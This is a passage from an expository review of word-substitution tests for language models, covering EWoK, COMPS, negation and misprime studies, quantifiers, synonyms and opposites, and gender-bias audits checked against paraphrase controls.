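| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | yes | 1.0 | no |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | no | 1.4 | yes |

In the second row, T1 is more probable than T2 in both contexts, so the preferred target stays the same. The item still gets a full point because each target is more probable in its matching context than in the other. In the last row, the preferred target changes with the context, but the item gets only half a point because T2 is more probable after C1 than after C2, its matching context.

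That last pattern can arise even in a model that distinguishes left from right correctly. Both targets begin with "The piano is", and the probability of those three words depends on the context. If they are four times as probable after C1 as after C2, that adds log 4 to d1 and subtracts log 4 from d2. Dividing the two C1 probabilities in the last row by four removes the effect. They become 0.10 and 0.05, both inequalities hold, and S is still 1.4. Some of the errors in an EWoK score may therefore reflect how probable the targets' subject is after each context. The near-identical contexts should keep this effect small, but only the shift removes it completely.

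### How models and people scored

Ivanova and colleagues produced the items from templates with slots for people, objects and places. The slots have restrictions so that most items make sense; for example, only an object that can bounce may fill the slot for something that bounces. They filled about 880 templates in five ways each, which gave 4,374 items in 11 domains. They then tested 20 models with openly available weights, from 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they asked 1,262 US residents whose first language was English to rate from 1 to 5 how much sense a context and target made together.

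Every model scored lower than the human raters, who scored 0.95. The best model, an instruction-tuned Falcon with 40 billion parameters, scored 0.80. Size helped only a little. Llama 3 scored 0.75 with 8 billion parameters and 0.78 with 70 billion. Scores varied much more between domains, as these seven of the 11 show.

| Domain | Example of a contrast | Models, mean | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
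| Social interactions | polite or rude → respecting or insulting | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Material dynamics | fabric or liquid → can fold or can pour | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Social relations | who pays whom a salary → who is the boss | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Physical dynamics | a speck on an object rotates or doesn't → the object rolls or slides | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Agent properties | which object someone likes less → which one they prefer | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
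| Physical relations | which object takes up more space → which is bigger | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Spatial relations | A is left of B → B is right of A | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

These scores come from the 2024 preprint. The abstract of the journal version, by Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2025), gives the same numbers of items, domains and models. It also reports that performance was highest on social interactions and social properties and lowest on physical and spatial relations.

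The human score measures the judgement of a crowd rather than the consistency of any one person, because each rater saw only one of the four combinations in an item. The raters sometimes made mistakes. In one item, a bakery is north of a man called Chao, Chao turns around, and the target puts the bakery south of him. Many raters found this combination plausible, although the bakery is still north of him. Other items were flawed because of the words used to fill their templates. One template describes an object that someone can't see because it is inside a container. This works for small things in closed boxes, but it also produced a cooler inside a car, which anyone could see through the windows.

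### Names, objects and word similarity

If a model's score depends only on its knowledge of a concept, replacing Ali with Chao or a piano with a crate shouldn't change it. Across the five fillings, though, scores varied by about 0.07 for two small models from Microsoft's Phi family and by about 0.02 for the human raters. A gap of a few points between two models on one filling is therefore weak evidence that one has more knowledge of the concepts.

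Ivanova and colleagues also tested how well simple word similarity could explain the scores. They used word2vec, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. They added up the word vectors in each context and each target, then matched each target to the context with the more similar total. This baseline scored 0.39, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

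The design of the items probably explains much of why the score is below chance. Many contexts differ only in word order, as in "the desk is bigger than the crate" and "the crate is bigger than the desk". Their totals are identical, so they are equally similar to the target and fail the rule, which requires one to be strictly higher. In items like the piano one, word similarity favours the wrong context, because "left" is more similar to "left" than to "right".

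Even so, the language models tended to do better in the domains and fillings where the baseline did better. Human accuracy showed no such relation. The baseline reaches only 0.39, so word similarity clearly doesn't fully explain a score of 0.80, but the models seem to benefit from it. That casts some doubt on the ranking of domains. Social interactions may be easy partly because "polite" and "respecting" are close in text, and spatial relations may be hard partly because closeness in text doesn't help there.

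Ivanova and colleagues partly settled this with a regression. The domain still predicted accuracy after they controlled for word frequency, sentence length and the type of contrast. With the same controls, accuracy on physical and spatial relations was not clearly above chance. The regression also explained why items with more common words had lower scores in the raw data. The two hardest domains use the most common words, but within a domain, items with more common words had higher scores. The regression did not include the word2vec score, so association could still be one cause of the differences between domains.

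### Probabilities, prompts and newer models

Ivanova and colleagues also gave the models the raters' task as a prompt. In a second prompted version, the model read both contexts and one target and chose the context that fitted the target better. Each prompt included two worked examples, and the models could output only valid numbers. Comparing probabilities still gave higher accuracy than prompting for nearly every model.

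Many models gave every item the same rating. The normal scoring rule hides this problem because a tie earns half credit. When Ivanova and colleagues required the right combination to have a strictly higher rating, accuracy fell to 0.59 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and to 0.02 for the 7-billion-parameter MPT model, although MPT's probabilities gave an accuracy of 0.73.

The newest models in this comparison, the two Llama 3 models, date from April 2024, so the scores don't show what current models can't do. The ranking of methods may also be out of date, since Pasternak found prompts more accurate than probabilities for the largest Gemma 4 models, though on a test of emphasis rather than world knowledge. The comparison also excluded closed commercial models. The project's web page, *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, links that choice to a wish for developers to disclose their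 training data, since a model trained on the test items could pass without the knowledge being tested.

*What Should Baby Models Read?* (2024) describes EWoK as part of the evaluation suite of BabyLM, a competition for models trained on small amounts of text. EWoK is limited to English, and its creators expect that other languages may need different concepts as well as translated sentences. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) uses different materials to test spatial reasoning in several languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Thai.

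### One property, two concepts

EWoK mostly concerns relations and events. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tests knowledge of the properties of everyday things by keeping the property fixed and swapping the concept. For example, it compares the probability of "can fly" after "A robin" with its probability after "A penguin". The model is correct if the property is more probable after the concept that has it.

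This comparison uses only the first of EWoK's two inequalities. The general frequency of "can fly" cancels because the phrase is the same on both sides, but a tendency for one of the nouns to make every statement about abilities more probable does not. Adding a property that penguins have and robins lack would supply the other two strings needed for a full preference shift.

The properties came from volunteers who listed features of everyday things. The volunteers left out obvious features, as writers do, and listed "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals. Misra and others filled such gaps by hand before building the test, and ended up with 521 concepts and 3,645 properties.

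Misra and colleagues expected the choice of wrong concept to matter, so they chose it in four ways. They either picked it at random or took the most similar concept that lacks the property, measuring similarity by position in a taxonomy, by shared properties, or by the words that appear nearby in text. For a zebra's stripes, the wrong concepts were a bat, a horse, a deer and a giraffe, respectively. The full test has 49,280 sentence pairs.

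The 22 models tested included versions of BERT and GPT-2, and the largest was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. The models did well when the two concepts had little in common, such as a bear and a bottle for "can breathe". With similar concepts, such as a walrus and a shark for "is a mammal", accuracy fell by as much as 25 points. The best result on any set of similar concepts was 76%, hardly better than the weakest model's 71% on random ones. GPT-J was right against all four wrong concepts more often than any other model, but in only 53% of cases, compared with about 6% for guessing.

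The drop was about the same for all three kinds of similarity. It resembles the gap in Kauf and colleagues' event sentences, where models also distinguished people from objects more reliably than they distinguished one person from another. In both cases, success on easy contrasts makes the model seem to know more about the concept than it does.

### New words and inherited properties

People who learn that a luna is a cat will assume that a luna has a tail. They transfer the properties of the category to the new member, which psychologists call property inheritance. A large shift for "cat" doesn't show that a model can do the same, so Misra and colleagues tested it with nonsense words:

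- A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly.
- A wug is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly.

The model should give "can fly" a higher probability in the first version. It can't do so by reproducing the memorized sentence "A robin can fly", because "wug" now comes directly before "can fly". On the 13,888 animal pairs, the models averaged 68.9%, slightly more than their 67.1% on the same pairs without the new word.

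Part of this success looks accidental. Models were right about the wug in 41.3% of the cases where they had been wrong about the plain sentences, even though the wug can't inherit a property that the model doesn't assign to its category. Misra and colleagues take these cases as a sign that the models use shortcuts. But 41.3% is below the 50% expected from guessing, and together the averages imply that models were right about the wug in roughly 82% of the cases where they had been right about the plain sentences. What a model had learned about robins therefore affected its predictions about the wug. The results don't show whether this happened through inheritance or merely because "robin" was near "fly", since "robin" appears in only one of the two versions.

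In their next test, Misra and colleagues removed that difference. Both versions begin with "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin." One then concludes that a wug can fly, and the other that a dax can. The versions differ only in the nonsense word before the property, so any help from having "robin" earlier in the text is available to both. To get the answer right, a model has to connect each new word with its category. Because the only change is from "wug" to "dax", this is also very close to a strict substitution test.

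Accuracy fell sharply and depended on the order of the sentences. The models averaged 59.2% when the penguin sentence came first and the robin sentence was next to the conclusion. They averaged 47.2%, which is not distinguishable from guessing, when the penguin sentence came between the robin sentence and the conclusion, as in the example.

The average hides that, among models that read from left to right, the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones when the penguin sentence came in between. GPT-J scored about 24%, which is 26.2 points below chance, even on items where it had been right about the plain sentences. A model that failed to connect the words would score near 50%, so GPT-J usually gave flying the higher probability after "dax", the word from the most recent sentence, although that sentence made the dax a penguin. BERT and similar models, which use the text on both sides of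 a word, also lost accuracy but showed no consistent effect of distance. GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters fell below chance on a small subset with the penguin sentence in between.

The choice of nonsense words doesn't explain the result. "Wug" comes from earlier research on language learning, where it is often a bird, so it may have appeared in the models' training data. When Misra and colleagues used randomly generated words instead, the models' preference stayed the same in 80% of cases on average. Changing "is a robin" to "is a type of robin" left the preference the same in 90% of cases.

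The study did not test people on the distracting sentences, so a failure here is a departure from correct reasoning but not necessarily from human behaviour. It also gave the models no worked examples, which might have made the task clearer but could also have taught a shortcut. The models date from 2022 or earlier, and current ones may not score below chance. The test exposed a weakness in the evidence that doesn't depend on the models' age: the same models that scored 68.9% with one new word were at chance when a second one appeared in between.

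## Opposites, negation, quantifiers and synonyms

Psychologists who study language have long changed single words in sentences to see how people react, and researchers now give many of the same sentences to language models. They make three kinds of changes. Replacing a word in the context, such as "most" with "few", is a substitution in the strict sense. Inserting a word such as "not" also produces a second prompt, so the formula for the preference shift still applies, but the tokens of the two prompts no longer line up. Replacing the completion leaves the context unchanged, so it gives a continuation preference but no shift.

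### Negation

"A robin is a bird" is true, "A robin is a tree" is false, and inserting "not" reverses both. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested whether the predictions of two BERT models (110 million and 340 million parameters) also reverse, using 72 sentences based on a 1983 study of human brain responses by Fischler and colleagues. Both models gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one in every sentence without "not" and in none of the sentences with it.

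Probabilities can shift even when the flip rate is zero, but the larger model's predictions suggest that "not" had little effect. Its five most probable words after "A robin is not a" were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

The brain responses in the 1983 study followed a similar pattern. Fischler and colleagues recorded the N400, an electrical response about 400 milliseconds after a word that varies with how well the word fits. By this measure, "bird" was the better fit even after "A robin is not a", although people know that the resulting sentence is false. On these items, BERT's predictions therefore resemble a fast human reaction more than a considered judgement.

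Hardly anyone would write these sentences, either. Ettinger added 16 items from a later study, half of them designed to sound natural. The larger BERT model always gave the true completion the higher probability in the natural negative sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very", but never in the less natural ones, such as one denying that vitamins are very bad. Ettinger suspects that the natural statements were more frequent in the training text. The percentages are rough with so few items, but the contrast shows that a test of "not" can also be a test of whether people write such sentences.

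Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, made the same insertion on a much larger scale. They produced 42,867 negated sentences from LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank facts, and compared how five models, including both sizes of BERT, ranked the possible fillers before and after the insertion. The rank correlation was above 0.85 in most cases.

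A high correlation between the rankings for a statement and its negation might mean little, since most words are absurd fillers with or without "not". Kassner and Schütze therefore also compared questions about different subjects, such as where Einstein and where Newton was born. In six of their eight sets of facts, changing the subject altered the rankings more than negating the statement did.

Adding "not" often changed the most probable word. In the larger BERT model, the top word stayed the same in at most 54% of cases in each set. Some changes made sense, such as "Ferrari" replacing "Toyota" after "Lexus is not owned by", but others didn't. The log-probability of "fly" was 1.8 higher than that of "sing" after "Birds can", and 3.3 higher after "Birds cannot". The shift is −1.5, so the negation strengthened the preference for "fly".

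One possible cause is that negated sentences are rare in training text. Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus with as many negative as positive sentences. Its adjectives came in pairs of opposites, so whenever a subject was good, it was also "not bad". The model completed about 90% of the training sentences correctly but only about 20% of the new ones. It did equally badly on new positive and negative sentences, so the failure wasn't specific to negation. When they trained it further on sentences labelled true or false, it classified all the new sentences correctly. This kind of network can therefore learn what "not" does, but predicting words in that corpus wasn't enough for the model to learn this.

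BERT is older and much smaller than current models, so its score of zero doesn't show whether they make the same mistake.

### Misleading primes

Kassner and Schütze also inserted a single misleading word at the start of a prompt. They called it a misprime, after the psychological term "prime" for a word that influences a later response. The larger BERT model favoured "fly" over "talk" by 2.3 in log-probability after "Birds can", but favoured "talk" by the same margin after "Talk? Birds can". This shift of 4.6 is slightly larger than the one in the invented example of hot and cold soup, although the inserted word gives no information about birds.

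They tried four versions on facts the model had originally completed correctly. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of their sets, and shows the word inserted before "Munich is located in" as an example.

| Inserted word | Example | Birthplaces | Wikidata facts, many-to-one | Common-sense facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Dinosaurs? | 11.7 | 22.1 | 52.1 |
| Right answer to a similar question | Somalia? | 44.7 | 48.3 | 59.6 |
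| Wrong answer that the model ranked high | Prussia? | 99.5 | 59.9 | 82.9 |
| The same, then 20 neutral sentences | Prussia? | 98.4 | 41.2 | 70.6 |

Random words serve as the control. Comparing the "Dinosaurs?" prompt with the original measures the effect of inserting a word, while comparing it with the "Prussia?" prompt measures the effect of substituting one word for another. The difference between the effects of "Dinosaurs?" and "Prussia?" is large for birthplaces and Wikidata facts. For common-sense facts, even a random word made the model lose half of its correct answers, so much of the damage there came from the odd form of the prompt.

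The words in the third version were wrong answers that the model already ranked high, so a smaller shift was enough to reverse the order. The extra losses therefore don't measure association alone. Still, the effect mostly persisted across 20 intervening sentences, and it matters for substitution tests. Replacing "hot" with "warm" in the soup prompt puts one of the two candidates into the prompt itself, so some of the resulting shift towards "warm" could be due to repetition.

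### Quantifiers

Quantifiers, unlike "not", can be substituted for one another. Changing "Most dogs chase" to "Few dogs chase" reverses which of the candidates "cats" and "trains" makes the statement true. Association favours "cats" in both versions, because dogs, chasing and cats occur together in text whatever the quantifier is.

In *Rarely a Problem?*, Michaelov and Bergen studied such swaps and concluded that larger models did worse with "few", but other researchers have challenged this. Whether a larger model looks worse can depend on the measure. Suppose a small model favours "cats" over "trains" by 2 after "most" and by 1 after "few", while a large one favours it by 5 and by 3. Both models still favour "cats" after "few", which makes the statement false, and the large model does so by a wider margin. But changing "most" to "few" reduces the large model's preference by 2 and the small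 model's by only 1. The large model is therefore worse if judged by its answers after "few", but better if judged by how much the quantifier changes its preference.

Truth is also an imperfect standard for judging a program that predicts text. Few dogs chase trains, but hardly anyone would write that. People tend to use "few" to deny something a reader might expect, and a reader is more likely to expect dogs to chase cats. A model could interpret "few" correctly and still give "cats" a higher probability than "trains". Items like Ettinger's sentence about smokers avoid this problem because people might write either version.

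### Opposites

Soup, weather and baths can all be hot or cold, so "hot" and "cold" occur in nearly the same contexts. If a model learns what words mean from the words around them, it will represent opposites similarly. A substitution test can therefore distinguish opposites only in the minority of contexts where their use differs, such as advice to let something cool.

Combining an opposite with "not" makes a harder test. Listeners tend to conclude that John is fairly short when told he isn't tall, but they are less ready to conclude that he is fairly tall when told he isn't short. The linguist Manfred Krifka offers one explanation, based on the idea that a negative adjective such as "short" already contains a hidden negation. "Not short" is then a double negative and much more complicated than "tall", so a speaker who uses it probably means something other than "tall". The effect should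 be stronger when the negation is visible, as in "unlucky".

Hénot-Mortier, in *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused*, looked for this asymmetry in GPT-2, XLNet, BERT and RoBERTa. The material was 107 pairs of adjectives, 48 of them with a visible negative part. Each pair filled two short texts:

- He is not tall. She too is short.
- He is not short. She too is tall.

Because of the word "too", the second sentence makes sense only if the first implies the same description. The first text should therefore be less surprising than the second. On average, this held for all four models except RoBERTa. In GPT-2, the difference was larger for pairs like "lucky" and "unlucky".

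The adjective in the context and the adjective at the end both change, so this isn't a strict substitution test. Measuring a preference shift requires four strings, and these texts are only two of them, so their difference mixes how surprising the first sentence is with how well the second follows from it. Hénot-Mortier measured surprisal word by word and found that GPT-2's result came from the first sentence. For GPT-2, negative adjectives had higher surprisal than positive ones in both positions, especially after "not". At the final adjective, where an inference from the first sentence should appear, the difference was the opposite of the one expected. BERT showed a different pattern, with part of its contrast on the pronoun "she", which is the same in both texts.

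Word frequency may explain some of this. The positive adjectives were more common than the negative ones, and GPT-2's surprisal fell as the adjectives became more frequent. Both texts contain both adjectives, so the added surprisal from a rarer word would cancel if it were the same in every context, but the word-by-word figures suggest that it is larger after "not", in which case it would not cancel.

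Tokenization also casts doubt on the result for "unlucky". GPT-2's tokenizer put a boundary after the negative prefix in only 21% of such adjectives, whereas one might expect the model to receive "un" as a separate token if the visible negation matters.

Hénot-Mortier also tested DeBERTa and RoBERTa models with extra training in judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both gave high probabilities to the inference from "not tall" to "short" and to the one from "not short" to "tall". DeBERTa rated the inference from the negated positive adjective ("not tall") higher than the other, as people do, but RoBERTa rated it lower. DeBERTa's ratings also rose with the frequency of the adjective in the conclusion. In the models' internal vectors, plain adjectives clustered with their opposites, and negated adjectives clustered with other negated ones.

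A stricter version would run the prompt "He is not tall. She too is" once as written and once with "short" in place of "tall", and compare the probabilities of "short" and "tall" as the next word in each case. This would cancel out any difference in how common the two words are in general. A tendency to repeat words from the prompt would favour the wrong answer, since the prompt contains the adjective that doesn't fit, so a shift in the right direction would be fairly good evidence that the model uses the negation.

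### Synonyms

A model that treats opposites as similar may confuse them with synonyms. *Evaluating Pretrained Causal Language Models for Synonymy*, by Ivan, Ramisch and Nasr (2025), cites a 2022 test in which BERT did little better than guessing at telling the two apart. Their own tests compare a synonym with wrong words other than opposites. They chose 200 sentences by hand, each containing a noun with several meanings, such as "character" in "She plays the character of a factory worker". "Role" is a synonym of "character" in that sense, while "quality" is a synonym in a different sense.

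They tested this contrast in three ways:

- **Substitution:** "role" or "quality" replaces "character" in the sentence.
- **Reference:** the original sentence stays, and the next one begins "This role" or "This quality".
- **Explicit relation:** the next sentence is "Character is a synonym of role" or the same with "quality".

In a second condition, ten random words such as "yoga" replaced "quality", and the model had to rate the synonym above all ten. The main models were Amber and two versions of OLMo, all trained only to predict text. These are the percentages of correct choices.

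| Test | Wrong alternative | Chance | OLMo 1B | OLMo 7B | Amber 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Synonym in another sense | 50 | 85 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Substitution | Ten random words | 9 | 87.5 | 88 | 83.5 |
| Reference | Synonym in another sense | 50 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 70 |
| Explicit relation | Synonym in another sense | 50 | 77 | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| Explicit relation | Ten random words | 9 | 69.5 | 89.5 | 64 |
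| Explicit relation, first sentence removed | Ten random words | 9 | 54 | 72.5 | 28.5 |

Two people who took the substitution test with the other-sense synonym averaged about 89%, not far above the models. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models of 7 or 8 billion parameters scored in a similar range on the tests that Ivan and colleagues repeated with them.

Only the first of these tests replaces a word in the context, while the other two change the completion. Even the first doesn't measure a preference shift. Ivan and colleagues scored whole sentences by perplexity, which is lower when the average token is more probable. For a model that reads from left to right, perplexity depends on how probable "role" is after "She plays the" and how probable "of a factory worker" is after "role". A common phrase such as "plays the role" can therefore lower the perplexity whatever the rest of the sentence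 means.

In a substitution test, a synonym should produce a shift close to zero. To check this, one could extend the sentence to "She plays the character of a factory worker in a new", take "film" and "factory" as the candidates, and replace "character" with "role". Replacing it with "quality", which is related to "character" but doesn't fit the sentence, gives a useful comparison. The accuracies in the table make a small shift for "role" plausible but don't establish it, since a model can identify a synonym as acceptable and still make different predictions after it.

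The same models did poorly when they had to produce a synonym instead of choosing one, and seldom completed "Character is a synonym of" with a correct word. Ivan and colleagues found that roughly half of the smaller OLMo model's errors were the word itself, a word with the same root, or something else from the context. This resembles the misprimes, where a word in the prompt also biased the prediction towards itself. Correct synonyms appeared much more often among ten sampled answers than as the single most probable answer, so the models did give them some probability.

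The errors also depended on the format. When the smaller OLMo model got an item right in the substitution test, it also got it right in the explicit relation test 83% of the time. Of the 30 items it got wrong in the substitution test, it got only 17 wrong in the relation test. Thirty items is a small sample, but a single failure is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a particular synonym.

### Relatedness against possibility

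Synonyms and opposites are both closely related words, and so are many pairs that are neither, like "disease" and "medication". Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested what happens when this kind of relatedness points to an impossible event. Their English items come from a study of human readers and offer five endings for a sentence such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the":

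| Ending | Possible | Typical | Related to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

The impossible endings are all things that can't discover anything because they aren't alive. Only the completion changes, so each comparison measures which continuation the model prefers, not how replacing a concept word shifts that preference. A model is correct if it gives the more sensible sentence a higher probability, whether the pair is possible and impossible or typical and atypical.

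Michaelov and colleagues list scores for 40 base models with up to 14 billion parameters, from families such as Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. Each comparison used 154 English sentence pairs. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy of any model, and the accuracy of two individual models.

| Comparison | Range over 40 models | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor over stamp | 0.96–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
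| doctor over medication | 0.86–0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| doctor over guest | 0.94–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| doctor over patient | 0.70–0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| patient over stamp | 0.87–0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| patient over medication | 0.69–0.79 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| guest over stamp | 0.68–0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| guest over medication | 0.17–0.43 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

With a typical ending such as "doctor", the models appear to distinguish possible events from impossible ones. This fits the high accuracy that Kauf and colleagues found for impossible events, where the alternative was also typical. When "guest" was compared with "medication", every model scored below the 0.50 expected from guessing. Gemma 2 9B gave the impossible sentence the higher probability in 83% of the pairs, too often for guessing, so something was biasing its predictions towards the wrong word.

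In Mandarin, the 25 models trained on the language had accuracies between 0.22 and 0.50 on the same comparison, though it used only 57 pairs. Accuracy didn't improve with more training or more parameters, either. Michaelov and colleagues followed ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through their training. In the largest model, accuracy for "doctor" over "medication" rose from 0.43 before training to 0.92 at the end, while accuracy for "guest" over "medication" fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Training had led the model to associate cures with both doctors and medication, and the association with medication outweighed whatever the model had learned about who can make discoveries.

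Word frequency also affects these comparisons, because "guest" and "medication" may not be equally common. In a regression on the English items, Michaelov and colleagues found that frequency mattered, but that relatedness and typicality also had independent effects. The test covers only one kind of impossibility. Sentences of this kind can also be read figuratively, although people in the original study rated the impossible ones as less plausible. All the models were base models of modest size, so we can't tell from the scores how a much larger current model would do.

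Relatedness affects people's predictions as well as models'. In an earlier study of readers that Michaelov and colleagues describe, a story about a museum visit ended with someone waiting in a long "line", "painting" or "toothbrush". The last two endings are both impossible, but readers' brain responses showed that they expected "painting" more than "toothbrush". Relatedness usually helps predict the next word, and it becomes a problem only when it conflicts with the facts.

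A preference shift removes the influence of word frequency but not of relatedness between words. Another experiment that Michaelov and colleagues cite shows this by changing only one word. Putting "airplane" instead of "table" before "I wanted to become a" made BERT more likely to predict "pilot", although the added word gives no information about what the speaker wanted.

Such a shift can flip the preference even when the meaning gives no reason for a flip. For example, "cure" could be replaced with "theft" in "The cure was discovered by the", with "guest" and "medication" as the candidates. Only a guest can discover anything, so "guest" is the right answer in both versions. If "medication" is three times as probable as "guest" with "cure", and "guest" is a hundred times as probable as "medication" with "theft", the preference flips and the shift has a size of 5.7, larger than the one for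 hot and cold soup. The preference for "medication" is a mistake, so this flip doesn't show that the model knows who discovers what. A swap in which association favours the wrong candidate, as "left" does when the correct answer is "right", gives much better evidence that a model has used the meaning of the word.

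## Gender words and instruction adjectives, tested against paraphrase

Audits for social bias use word substitution. An auditor takes a text such as a patient description, changes "male" to "female" along with the pronouns, and gives a model both versions. If the diagnosis changes, the auditor attributes the change to the patient's gender, since the rest of the text stayed the same.

This conclusion can be wrong, because models also change their answers when someone merely rewords a text. Yang and colleagues took 919 medical exam questions where gender was not medically relevant. They swapped the patient's gender in one version and reworded one sentence, without changing its meaning, in another. A model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the rewording. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, so the 14.9% alone is not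 strong evidence of bias.

### Two changes in every edit

An auditor can change a patient's gender in a prompt only by changing the words that express it, such as "Patient gender: female", "a 28-year-old woman" or just "she". If a model responds differently to these wordings, gender has no single effect on its output. Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical treatments. The effect of losing ten kilos, for instance, depends on whether a person lost them through exercise or illness. The assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same effect is called treatment variation irrelevance, and Yang and colleagues argue that edits to prompts violate it.

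Replacing a word changes the prompt's meaning as intended, but it also changes incidental properties, such as how common the word is and which words usually occur near it. The calculated preference shift includes the effects of both, because the incidental effects of "female" are present in only one version of the prompt.

One remedy would be to try many wordings and check that the effect stays the same. Yang and colleagues instead measured how much effect a change of wording has by itself. Let x be the original prompt, x' the prompt after the targeted edit, x'' a paraphrase, and D the size of the change in the model's output, such as a divergence. They tested whether the average of

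D(x, x') − D(x, x'')

is greater than zero. For flip rates, they compared the two rates directly.

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the targeted edit. When Llama 3.1 8B judged whether patients could manage at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. Comparing a targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes much more text would therefore understate the edit's effect, and using one that changes much less would overstate it. Yang and colleagues measured the share of tokens that each targeted edit changed and had GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that came as close as possible to that share. In one 58-token description, the gender swap changed one token, so the matching paraphrase only changed a "somewhat intense" ache to a "fairly intense" one.

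### Medical decisions

The paper introducing MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions, concluded that gender and writing style influence models more than they influence human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with paraphrases as a control. They used two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and three yes/no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as lab tests. They edited the descriptions in four ways: swapping the gender words, removing them, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. They applied five measures of change to each combination of model, question and edit, which made 120 tests.

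Only 5 of the 120 were significant after a correction for the number of tests. All five concerned colourful language and the smaller model, and none concerned gender. These five may slightly overstate the effect, because the colourful versions changed so much text that some paraphrases could not match the amount of change.

The results depended heavily on the choice of control. The uncertain and colourful versions both had clear effects compared with adding one irrelevant sentence about a family member coming to the appointment, but they also changed far more text than that sentence did. Another possible control is the variation in answers when the unchanged prompt is run repeatedly. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's effect exceeded this random variation, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

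A test this strict might miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues also asked "Is this patient male?", a question whose answer must depend on gender. The gender swap flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's, while paraphrases flipped about 3% and 0%, respectively. This shows that the method can detect a strong effect.

The test can still miss a weak effect. No paraphrase preserves meaning perfectly, and in a medical text even a small rewording can change how serious a symptom sounds. Some of the model's changes after a paraphrase are therefore reasonable responses to a change in meaning, which makes the test conservative, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A sample of 100 descriptions is also small. On the 919 exam questions, a 70-billion-parameter model did respond modestly more to gender than to paraphrase, with flip rates of 7.4% for gender and 6.0% for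 paraphrase.

These medical tests also mainly compare the size of the changes rather than their direction. Suppose paraphrases push a model's answers in random directions, while changing "male" to "female" always makes a clinic visit less likely. The two kinds of edit could flip equally many answers, but only the gender swap would put one group at a disadvantage.

### A shift that rarely changes the answer

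To measure direction as well as size, Yang and colleagues used a version of the preference shift on Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They selected 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The prompt gave a biography and asked for the person's profession, with "A" for professor and "B" for nurse. The logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" is the continuation preference L. They then swapped all the gendered words and estimated the average effect with a regression:

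change in L = β × d + error

Here d is 1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. The estimate of β was −0.52 for Qwen3-8B and −0.49 for Qwen3-32B. Changing the person from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by about 39%. Changing the person from female to male raised the log-odds by the same amount. Both results were far too consistent to be due to chance.

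Yet almost no answers flipped. The values of L had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so for most biographies the models gave one answer a probability close to 1. If L starts at 8, a drop of 0.5 changes the probability of "professor" from 0.9997 to 0.9994. A drop of 0.5 can reverse the answer only if L starts between 0 and 0.5.

As a rough estimate, if the values of L followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 17, only about 1.2% of them would lie between 0 and 0.5. The values probably form two clusters, one of obvious professors and one of obvious nurses, which would leave even fewer in that range. For Qwen3-32B, the gender swap flipped 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrases did. Judged by flips alone, the model would seem practically unbiased, but the same shift would change more answers if the biographies were shorter or vaguer.

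The number of items also affects whether a shift stands out from the effects of rewording. DiscrimEval tests for discrimination in important decisions, using 70 scenarios that vary a person's gender, race or age. One change of race shifted the log-odds of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by 1.00, twice the effect in Bias-in-Bios, but none of the 14 demographic contrasts had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase. Random effects of wording average out much less over 70 scenarios than over 4,472 biographies. Yang and colleagues therefore take a null result to mean that the effect is indistinguishable from that of a paraphrase, not necessarily that it is absent.

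### Separating a gender word from a name

Many audits change a person's name along with the gender, so either could cause a change in the model's answer. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used 9,346 pairs of emergency department patient descriptions that differed in both. Five models assigned each patient an urgency level from 1 to 5. Changing the name and gender together changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of the answers, depending on the model.

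For two of the models, Young and Matthews also made the changes separately. One version changed only the gender word and pronouns. Another changed only the name, to one typical of the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" to "Aaliyah", which works much like a paraphrase. The ratios in the table compare how often the female and male versions got the less urgent level. A ratio of 2 means the female version got it twice as often. For the name-only swap, the ratio measures only whether changing names has an uneven effect, because the gender stays the same.

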